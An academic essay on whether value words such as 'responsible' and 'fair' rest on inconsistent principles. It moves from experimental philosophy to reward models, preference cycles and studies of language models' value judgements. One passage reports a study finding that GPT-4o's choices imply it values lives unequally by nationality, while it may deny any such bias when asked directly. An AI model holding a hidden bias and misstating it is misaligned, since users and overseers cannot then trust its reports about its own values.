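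Showing that the principles come from competence is harder. Eklund argues that evidence about the world can overturn an ordinary belief, however widely held, but that only logic and other convictions of the same standing seem able to overturn our convictions about what a person can survive. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive. Johnston held that we have good reason to accept the principles for ordinary cases, but not for all cases. On one reading, he meant that our concept does not cover splitting, and that we go wrong by extending familiar rules to strange cases. W. V. Quine similarly doubted that words have a logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. Eklund replies that we share intuitions about these strange cases. That is some evidence for his view, but people who learned the same rules might also extend them in the same mistaken way.

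Even a firm and widespread belief about persons need not guide how people use the words "same person". Many people believe that to be the same person is to have the same soul. Johnston pointed out that we have no direct way to check anyone's soul, yet we are certain that the friend who comes down to breakfast is the one who went up to bed. If he is right, people who believe in souls do not rely on that belief when they recognise each other, and a survey that asked them what makes someone the same person would give a misleading picture of their competence with the words.

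If the principles for "same person" do conflict, and it is indeterminate who the original woman is, that indeterminacy affects practical decisions, whereas leaving the truth value of the liar sentence L indeterminate has no effect on daily life. If the woman robbed a bank before the storm, a judge has to decide whether to punish Lefty. If she knows that the storm is coming and that Lefty will be in pain, she has to decide whether to dread the pain as her own. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity is not what matters in survival, and that we should care about psychological continuity even where identity fails. A theory of what "same person" refers to could not establish this conclusion alone, because the conclusion is about what we should care about.

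### Loeb's moral incoherentism

In 2008 the philosopher Don Loeb suggested that moral words might be incoherent. He was writing about the long dispute between cognitivists and non-cognitivists. Cognitivists hold that someone who calls an act wrong expresses a belief, which may be true or false, while non-cognitivists hold that she expresses some other state of mind, such as disapproval. Both sides claim to describe how people talk about morality, but Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*, reports Loeb's complaint that neither has studied this systematically.

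Loeb guessed that such research would find no coherent account that fits everyone's use of words like "right" and "wrong". Perhaps some people use them to state beliefs and others do not, and some may mean nothing by them. He also suspected that some people use moral words in a way that commits them to holding both that there are objective moral facts and that there are none. He called this view moral incoherentism. He thought that if it is correct, people who use moral language are not talking about anything, so there are no moral facts for them to describe.

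Only the last of these possibilities, in which one person has both commitments, resembles Eklund's idea of an inconsistent word. In the others, speakers differ or have nothing definite in mind. Loeb's conclusion also does not follow if Eklund is right about reference. Sayre-McCord finds two views in Loeb's proposal, one that moral words express a concept nothing could satisfy, like that of a round square, and the other that they express no concept at all. Eklund's theory adds the possibility that the principles for "wrong" conflict but something still comes close enough to satisfying them for the word to refer.

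Sayre-McCord's main objection is that Loeb studies the wrong people. Theories of moral language, he argues, describe what people do when they genuinely engage in moral thought, and many who use the word "wrong" may not be doing that. He compares this to talk about God. If you doubt that God exists and someone tells you that God is just love and mystery, which you already believe in, you would say that he had changed the subject. If he then proved that most people nowadays mean only love and mystery by "God", you would need other words to express your doubt to them, but he would not have answered it. Similarly, Loeb's evidence might show that fewer people think about morality than we supposed.

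Sayre-McCord argues that the theories can still be refuted, because philosophers on both sides largely agree about the central cases. He also grants that the evidence could support some version of incoherentism. His restriction to genuine moral thinkers resembles Eklund's restriction to competent speakers and carries a similar risk. If we decided that anyone with conflicting commitments was not really thinking about morality, no evidence could show that a moral word was inconsistent.

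Michael Gill's reply to Loeb, *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*, uses "variability thesis" for the idea that ordinary moral thought contains both cognitivist and non-cognitivist elements. Gill's position is milder than Loeb's in that the mixture need not be incoherent. A woman may express a belief when she tells a jury that the fraud was wrong, and vent her anger when she shouts "wrong" at the television. These two uses of the word would not contradict each other.

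The view that moral talk rests on a mistake does not imply Eklund's theory either. Kalf, in a doctoral thesis, argues that moral statements carry a commitment to a robust kind of categorical normativity, meaning roughly that moral requirements bind people whatever they want. He considers this commitment non-negotiable, so that anyone who denies it has changed the subject. Since he thinks there is no such normativity, he concludes that moral statements are always untrue. But this mistake involves a single false commitment, which need not conflict with any other principle. Kalf's test is also stricter than Eklund's, since Eklund would allow a person to reject the commitment for a good reason and still talk about morality.

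Asking people whether moral claims are objective may not settle the matter. Suppose they answered that it is a fact that robbery is wrong but a matter of opinion whether abortion is. This would be a strange way to talk if "wrong" always had the same status, and Loeb might count it as evidence of a double commitment. But people might simply call a claim a fact when they are sure of it, or use "matter of opinion" to be polite about controversial subjects. Loeb did not want to rely mainly on questionnaires about the nature of morality. He wanted research into how people actually think and speak, including commitments they are unaware of.

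Even if speakers were clearly committed to both principles, competence might not require accepting them. Someone who thinks that moral claims merely report the customs of one's society may be wrong about morality, but she can still follow an argument about whether a war is wrong, recognise which remarks are relevant and change her mind for the usual reasons. She seems to understand the word "wrong" fully. Objectivity therefore seems more like something speakers have theories about than like the T-schema, which people apply whenever they call a statement true.

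### Two answers about responsibility

"Responsible" is a more promising candidate, because people in experiments have given opposite answers to what looks like a single question. The question is whether anyone could be morally responsible if determinism were true, that is, if earlier events made every event inevitable. Compatibilists think so, and incompatibilists disagree. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found in 2005 that most people seemed to be compatibilists. In their scenario, a supercomputer predicts, twenty years before Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank on a certain day, and he does. 83 per cent of participants said he was morally blameworthy.

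Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, suspected that whether people think moral responsibility is compatible with determinism depends on how they are asked. They told undergraduates at the University of Utah about two universes. In Universe A, past events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. If John decides to have French fries, then given the past, he had to decide that. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. More than 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

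Each student then answered a question about responsibility. Some read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72 per cent said Bill was fully morally responsible. Others were asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, and 86 per cent said no. Nichols and Knobe also tried other stories, and Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* gives the percentages for two of them.

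| Question about Universe A | Answered that the person was, or could be, fully responsible |
|---|---|
| Bill burns down the house with his family inside | 72% |
| Bill stabs his wife and children, told in one sentence | 50% |
| Bill stalks and rapes a stranger | 64% |
| Mark cheats on his taxes | 23% |
| Any person, no particular act | 14% |

When the rapist and the tax cheat lived in Universe B, the figures were 95 and 89 per cent.

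An inconsistency theorist could explain the pattern with two principles:

- **Willing wrongdoing:** anyone who knowingly and willingly does something terrible is responsible for it.
- **Inevitability:** nobody is responsible for an act that events before her birth made inevitable.

The two principles are consistent with each other, but they cannot both be true in a universe where earlier events make somebody willingly commit a terrible crime. The story about Bill would bring the first principle to mind, and the general question would bring up the second. Bernard Williams had found something similar with stories in which two people seem to exchange bodies. Our verdict about who is who depends on how he tells the story.

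People do not split, so the principles for "same person" never conflict in practice. If the explanation is correct, the two principles for "responsible" might. Most of the students thought that human decisions are not inevitable, and if they are right, these principles never conflict in practice either. But if they are wrong, the principles conflict in every actual case of willing murder.

### Other explanations of the two answers

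The results suggest that many individuals have both inclinations, even though different students judged Bill and answered the general question. If the figures held for the whole population, at most 28 per cent would deny that Bill is responsible, and at most 14 per cent would accept that people in Universe A can be responsible. At least 58 per cent would therefore give both of the conflicting answers if asked on separate occasions. With the one-sentence story about the stabbing, the minimum is 36 per cent. These are rough estimates from small groups of students.

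Nichols and Knobe thought the most likely explanation was a "performance error". On this account, people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility and apply it correctly to the general question, but become too angry to apply it when they read about Bill murdering his children. Jennifer Lerner and colleagues had found that people who had just watched a film of a bully beating up a teenager held others more responsible for unrelated acts. The tax cheat case also supports this explanation, since his story is as specific as the rapist's but arouses less feeling. If anger produces the verdict on Bill, Willing wrongdoing may not be part of anyone's understanding of "responsible", in which case there is no conflict.

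Later research has weakened this explanation. Cova reports that the difference between the specific and the general question has held up in several countries, but other researchers had great difficulty reproducing the difference between the rapist and the tax cheat. Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, combined the results of such studies and concluded that emotional reactions have little effect on beliefs about free will. Cova and colleagues also tested patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional responses. The performance-error account predicts that these patients will excuse people like Bill more often than others do, but the patients mostly held such people responsible, as healthy participants did.

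Cova prefers Nahmias and Dylan Murray's explanation that the general question is the one that misleads people. When students read that the past completely causes every decision, they may think this means that people's thoughts and desires make no difference to what they do. Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that nobody would be responsible in such a world. The story about Bill prevents this misunderstanding because he kills his family to be with his secretary.

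In an earlier study, Nahmias described a planet on which scientists had discovered what causes every decision. When the causes were thoughts, desires and plans, 77 per cent of participants said that the inhabitants deserved credit or blame. When the causes were brain processes, 19 per cent said so. The planet was equally deterministic in both versions, so determinism itself cannot account for the difference. If the students reacted to Universe A in the same way, they accepted that people are not responsible for acts in which their own minds played no part. That principle is compatible with Willing wrongdoing.

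David Rose and Nichols objected that the causation may run the other way, so that people first decide that nobody in Universe A is responsible and then infer that nobody's desires matter. Their statistical model fitted the answers better than the rival one. Gunnar Björnsson found that people who agreed that an agent's desires had no effect were, if anything, slightly more likely to agree that earlier events worked through those desires. That makes it doubtful that the respondents understood the questions as the researchers intended.

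Cova answered the second objection with a study in which a scientist, John, gets Bill to kill John's aunt. In some versions John takes control of Bill's body, in others he plants an irresistible urge in Bill's mind, and in others he pays him. Even when John had taken over Bill's body, participants on average agreed slightly that events had worked through what Bill believed and wanted. So Björnsson's question does not measure what he hoped. Cova replied to the first objection with simulated data in which beliefs about whether people's desires matter caused the verdicts on free will. Once he had added enough noise to the measure of those beliefs, the wrong causal model fitted best. These replies save the hypothesis from two objections, but they also show that it is hard to learn what people think about determinism from whether they agree with survey statements.

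The word "responsible" may also be ambiguous. In a study by Shaw and Blakey, more participants gave incompatibilist answers when the researchers explicitly mentioned non-retributive options, which do not treat suffering as something the offender deserves. Shaw and Blakey suggest that many participants in earlier studies may not have been thinking about desert when they called an offender responsible. Someone who wants to lock Bill up to protect other people can call him responsible in one sense and deny that he deserves to suffer, without contradicting herself.

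Knobe and Nichols later looked for a deeper source of the conflict. According to *Moral Responsibility And The Self*, they argued in 2011 that people find it hard to hold someone responsible when a description of his behaviour follows the standard models of cognitive science. They attributed this difficulty to stable features of how people understand the self, not to superficial confusion. That would make the conflict harder to dismiss. But this understanding of the self could still be a false theory that most people share, and it need not be part of what "responsible" means.

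### What evidence would show conflicting principles

Psychologists and philosophers of language use the word "competence" differently, which makes it easy to read too much into these experiments. When Nichols and Knobe ask whether a judgment reflects competence, they are asking whether it comes from the mental system that people normally use to assign responsibility, working as it usually does. They draw a comparison with judgments of probability, where many psychologists think that people correctly apply faulty criteria. But someone who reasoned perfectly about probability, without using those criteria, would still understand the word "probable". So even if both answers about Universe A come from systems that are working normally, we can't conclude that both principles are constitutive of "responsible".

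In a better experiment, researchers would ask the same people both questions, after checking that they do not think determinism prevents thoughts and desires from affecting what people do. The researchers would also specify one sense of the word, for example by asking whether Bill deserves to suffer for what he did. If the answers still conflicted, ambiguity and misunderstanding would be less likely explanations.

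Nichols and Knobe told 19 people that the two common answers were inconsistent and asked which they would keep. Ten kept the general claim that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine kept the verdict that Bill is responsible. Eklund might expect such a split if two assignments of semantic values were equally good, but we would also expect it if people were guessing. It would have been more useful to ask whether the answer they gave up still seemed right. A line of the liar argument usually still seems right to people after they reject it, but an answer they gave because they misread a question does not.

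None of this would distinguish a constitutive principle from a belief that is merely hard to give up. To do that, we would have to study how people react to a speaker who rejects one of the principles without giving a reason. She might say, for instance, that Bill planned the fire, understood what he was doing and wanted to do it, but that these facts don't even tend to make him responsible. We could ask participants whether she is mistaken about Bill or doesn't know what "responsible" means. To check whether they can tell these two kinds of mistake apart, we could also ask them about someone who calls a married man a bachelor and someone who doubts that the sun will rise tomorrow.

 

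The existing debate offers some evidence. Compatibilists and incompatibilists have argued for centuries, and they accuse each other of many errors but rarely of not understanding "responsible". This does not refute the inconsistency theory, since a philosopher may be inclined to accept a principle and still reject it. But some people may never have been inclined to accept Inevitability, and they seem to blame, excuse and forgive as competently as anyone. Willing wrongdoing has a better claim to be constitutive, because it is hard to imagine teaching someone the word without examples of it. However, a single constitutive principle does not make a word inconsistent.

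### If a word's role fixes what it refers to

Even if both principles were constitutive, they might not determine what "responsible" refers to. So far the discussion has assumed that a word refers to whatever best fits its principles. Eklund notes that philosophers who follow Jackson and Lewis treat value terms this way too.

The view that a word refers to whatever best fits the principles its users accept faces a well-known difficulty. A community might use "wrong" as we do, to advise, to criticise and to decide what not to do, but accept very different principles about which acts are wrong. On this view, their word probably refers to something different from ours. When they call an act wrong and we say it isn't, both sides could then be right, as when someone from England and an American use "football" for different games. Yet we seem to disagree about what to do.

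In his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Eklund examines an alternative, on which a normative word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. If two words have the same role, such as settling what to do, they refer to the same thing, however much their users disagree about which acts they apply to. He links this idea to a strong form of realism, on which reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. Such a realist would face a problem if another community could have a word with the same role as our "right" but a different reference. She would say that we should do what is right, but members of that community could make the parallel claim with their word and recommend something else.

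On this alternative, if a word's role fixes its reference, competent speakers can still be drawn to inconsistent principles, but those principles no longer constrain what the word refers to. Suppose the role of "responsible" is to settle who deserves blame. Whether Bill is responsible then depends on whether he deserves blame, not on which principle speakers give more weight. People could feel torn between Willing wrongdoing and Inevitability, but there would be a correct answer, and at least one of the principles would be false.

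This works only if something in the world determines who deserves blame. A role can't pick out a property if no property is suited to fill it, and someone who doubts that reality favours any way of acting will think that none is. She may then have to rely on the principles people accept, including any conflicts among them.

The role itself may also impose conflicting requirements. A word like "ought", used for the final verdict on what to do, has one main use, but we use "responsible" to decide whom to resent, who should pay for the damage and whom to punish. In Universe A, it might be right to make Bill pay for the house and to keep him away from other people, but wrong to make him suffer on the grounds that he deserves it. No single property would then fit all these uses, even if every speaker's principles were consistent. A court that had to sentence Bill would need to decide which use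 of the word its own rules involved.

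## What an AI could learn from the use of an inconsistent value term

Suppose further research showed that competence with "responsible" does dispose people to accept both Willing wrongdoing and Inevitability. They would go on blaming and excusing each other, and a developer could train an AI system on what they said. The system might then learn any of three things about the word:

1. how competent speakers are disposed to use it
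2. what its semantic value is
3. whether it applies in cases that nobody has discussed yet

Nobody seems to have applied inconsistency theories to the values of AI systems. The distinction is an inference from those theories, not a claim that Eklund or his critics make.

### Dispositions, semantic values and new cases

A description of speakers' dispositions can be consistent even if the principles they are disposed to accept are not. A system that had learned that speakers are disposed to accept both Willing wrongdoing and Inevitability could predict that most students will call Bill responsible and that most will deny that anyone in Universe A can be. The system would not have to call anyone responsible itself, since, as Eklund allows, one can understand an inconsistent expression without using it.

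Still, these dispositions are hard to learn from text, because what people write also reflects their beliefs, manners and moods. A system could predict which claims people almost never deny without learning which of them are constitutive. To learn that, it would need examples of how people react to someone who rejects a principle for no reason, and such examples are rare.

What the system could learn about the word's semantic value depends on which theory of content is right.

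| Theory of content | Semantic value of an inconsistent "responsible" | What a learner could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Eklund's closest fit | One acceptable assignment, several, or none if nothing fits well enough | The best candidates, given a measure of closeness |
| Patterson's simple theory | None, because the word is meaningless | Only what speakers believe the word means |
| Unger's view of vague words, extended to value terms | The empty set | That nobody is responsible, however often people say otherwise |
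| Scharp's view of "true", extended to value terms | One content, whose truth depends on who assesses it | A rule for each context of assessment |
| Reference fixed by the word's role | Whatever suits the role, if anything does | Who deserves blame, for which speakers' principles are only evidence |

More data would not always help. If two assignments are exactly tied on Eklund's view, a larger sample of speech will show the tie more clearly but will not break it. If the word's role fixes its reference, a system could match what speakers say in every case and still be wrong about who is responsible, because the speakers might be wrong.

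In new cases, the system can rely on a verdict only where the best assignments agree. Suppose, in the case of Ann and Ben's £90, that equal shares and equal hourly pay were both constitutive of "fair", and that the word had two acceptable assignments, one satisfying each principle. If Ann and Ben had each worked four and a half hours, £45 each would be fair on both assignments. But Ann worked twice as long as Ben, so £45 each is fair on only one assignment, and £60 for Ann and £30 for Ben is fair only on the other. It is therefore indeterminate whether either division is fair. The system could still safely say that giving Ben £60 and Ann £30 would be unfair, because it is unfair on both assignments.

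It may not be obvious that a new case is disputed. If everyone in the training data worked the same hours, both principles would fit the data perfectly. The system might learn only one and apply it confidently to Ann and Ben, and its developer would have seen no errors beforehand. Even a system that checked several assignments could miss one that disagreed, because it could not tell which ones to check without a measure of closeness.

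### What a reward model does with a cycle

Developers seldom say which of these they want a system to learn. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most leave values undefined and rely on preferences instead.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. They then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. If A and B are the scores of responses a and b, the probability that a person prefers a to b is

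P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of about 0.85 gives 70 per cent. Developers choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose people compare each pair of three responses 100 times. They choose a over b 70 times, b over c 70 times, and c over a 70 times. No scores can reproduce this, since a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. The best-fitting scores are those at which each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Response a won 70 comparisons with b and 30 with c, for a total of 100 out of 200, and b and c also won 100 each. Equal scores predict these totals, so they are the best fit, and the model gives each response a 50 per cent chance of winning any comparison.

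Three equal scores are coherent, but they don't show whether people were indifferent between all three responses or had a clear preference in every pair. Either could produce the same scores.

The scores can be even more misleading if some comparisons are missing. Suppose nobody had compared c with a. In the best fit, a would score 0.85 higher than b, and b 0.85 higher than c. These scores would match all the available data exactly, but they would predict that people choose a over c 84 per cent of the time, when the true figure would be 30 per cent.

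*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) traces this limitation to the assumption that a single reward determines what people prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows more generally that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers each option to the next and the last to the first. Under what it calls mild assumptions, the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. A single cycle among thousands of responses is enough, so the result doesn't imply that most sets of three responses form cycles.

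Some methods remove preference cycles before anyone fits the scores. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure that infers that a person prefers x to z once she has preferred x to y and y to z. Her recorded preferences can't contain a cycle, even if she would have chosen z over x. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects cyclic labels, or gives them less weight, when they contradict a trusted reward model. On subjective questions, it reports 84 per cent agreement for its combination of human and AI labelling, compared with 76 per cent for human labelling alone. This higher agreement is a good reason to use the pipeline if cycles come from carelessness, but if they come from conflicting principles, cleaning the data hides the conflict.

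### Inconsistent choices and inconsistent principles

A cycle in people's choices does not show that they are using an inconsistent word. Suppose three people rank the responses as follows:

- Priya: a, b, c
- Tom: b, c, a
- Lena: c, a, b

Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the group's preferences form a cycle although each person's ranking is consistent. But this can't fully explain a cycle in which each majority is 70 per cent. Anyone with a fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three majority choices, so the percentages could add up to at most 200, and here they add up to 210. If the same people made all the comparisons, some of them must not have followed a fixed ranking.

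An annotator whose preferences form a cycle need not be following contradictory principles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles can arise because different attributes matter most to her in different comparisons. She might choose one response for its accuracy, another for its clarity and a third for its tone. The paper also reports a result by Qin and colleagues that developers cannot identify the types of annotator in a mixed group from pairwise choices alone. They would have to ask people to rank at least three responses.

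Language models can make inconsistent choices even when the word they are applying is consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models repeatedly compare 50 American cities by population. The models' choices were less consistent than any single ranking with random errors would predict. The researchers then fitted a mixture of several rankings to each model's answers. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of these rankings put Denver third, and the dominant one put it 41st. Denver is the country's 19th largest city. The conflict reflects the model's confusion about Denver and gives no reason to think that the principles for "greater population" are inconsistent.

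Conversely, people can make consistent choices with an inconsistent term. If Eklund is right, the principles for "heap" are inconsistent, but people shown two piles and asked which is more clearly a heap would nearly always choose the larger one. A Bradley-Terry model would fit these choices well, with scores that rise with the number of grains. The scores would not show where piles stop being heaps, which is where the principles conflict.

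### Unstable and conflicting human feedback

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and any past violent crimes. They analyzed responses from 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

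On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. Answers were more stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly balanced. People waver over any close decision, so this instability need not come from conflicting principles, although an inconsistency theorist would expect such conflict to cause it. Some participants changed their answers because they came to consider fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Predictive models made more errors about the people whose choices were least stable.

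The study does not show how often people's preferences form cycles, since someone can change her mind about one pair without producing a cycle. It also does not show that conflicting principles are part of a word's meaning.

Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings in human answers to the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. A model with three orderings fit best. One, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors and executives over them, and the third had the remaining 15 per cent. The conflict may be between people, between inclinations in the same person, or both. If it is only between people, it doesn't show that a word is inconsistent, just as Ann and Ben's quarrel over fair pay doesn't.

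AI companies publish specifications of how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve models on over 300,000 scenarios that required a choice between values. The test revealed contradictions between the principles in these specifications. Models violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often in the scenarios where they disagreed most with one another.

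These principles conflict, but they resemble the rule of the secretaries' club. A company wrote them, and a person can understand "helpful" and "harmful" without accepting them. The company can also remove the contradiction by rewriting the document. If the conflict were in the meaning of "harmful", rewriting the document would remove it only if the new version replaced the word or gave it a new meaning.

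*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes how the people who label the data have to interpret vague principles and decide which takes priority in each case. Buyl and colleagues, in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), examined how often annotators favour one principle over another when the two conflict, and found that the order of priority varied between datasets and between annotators. These priorities do not necessarily measure the weights that Eklund leaves open, which concern how much each principle contributes to what a word refers to. An annotator may put helpfulness first because she thinks it matters more for the task.

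### Do language models' own value judgements cohere?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models have coherent values of their own. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which outcome it preferred. They then fitted a statistical model in which every outcome has an average value with some random variation. It fitted the answers of larger language models better, and for the largest, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent. If the answers had been random, the chance would have been 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three outcomes are cycles.

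The low rate shows that the larger models' choices were far from random, but it varies with the task and the model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when language models judged long answers to questions, cycles occurred in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

A model's choices may also be consistent with each other but conflict with its statements elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly.

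Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of the outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, in 16 configurations of various models. A coherent model should choose each version at least as often as the less desirable one before it. On average, this held at every step in only 59.5 per cent of the sequences. Yet the models chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3 per cent of the time, so they distinguished better versions from worse ones when comparing them directly.

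Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is strict, since a single small dip, say from 50 to 48 per cent, makes a sequence fail. The choices did follow the intended order overall, and an outcome's place in that order helped predict choices the researchers had held back. But the test is also lenient because a flat sequence passes, so a model that never chose any version of an outcome over a certain statement would count as perfectly coherent on that sequence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 per cent with its reasoning mode on, but its average choices changed notably little from one version to the next, so part of its score may reflect insensitivity to the differences.

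The results also cast doubt on the claim that coherence grows with scale. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3 per cent with reasoning on, and the full GPT-5.4 scored 58.6. Turning on reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7. Models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training data. If so, the models may have learned quite accurately how people talk about these subjects, but we would still not know whether the contradictions lie in the meanings of words or only between people who disagree.

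Chawla and colleagues found a clearer example of a value conflict within one model. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The models' choices remained inconsistent when the researchers kept the wording and option order fixed. A mixture of preference orderings usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering. The researchers admit that random errors correlated across comparisons could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence for the separate orderings.

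By contrast, a single ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, and it resembled the dominant human ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The model's choices were more coherent than the human ones. Someone who saw only the model's answers would have no reason to suspect that a quarter of the weight in the human data belonged to an ordering with the opposite priorities.

Most of these studies force models to choose, which may make the answers look more definite than they are. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues do not replicate when a model can say it is indifferent. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2 to 100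 per cent across models.

For many models, a ranking of the values based only on the decisive answers matched forced choices in concrete dilemmas much better than a ranking based on forced answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

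If a value term is inconsistent, "depends" is sometimes the best answer, because acceptable assignments can disagree. *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* similarly argues that researchers should not treat consistency as an unqualified good, and that a model may be inconsistent if it has good reasons and makes them clear. But a model that answers "depends" to nearly everything has not learned where the principles conflict. Researchers could test whether a model has learned this by asking about three ways of paying Ann and Ben: £45 each for equal hours, £45 each when Ann worked twice as long, and £60 for Ben when Ann worked twice as long. If the two principles about pay were both constitutive of "fair", a model that had learned how they interact would call the first division fair and the third unfair, and say that the second satisfies one principle but not the other.
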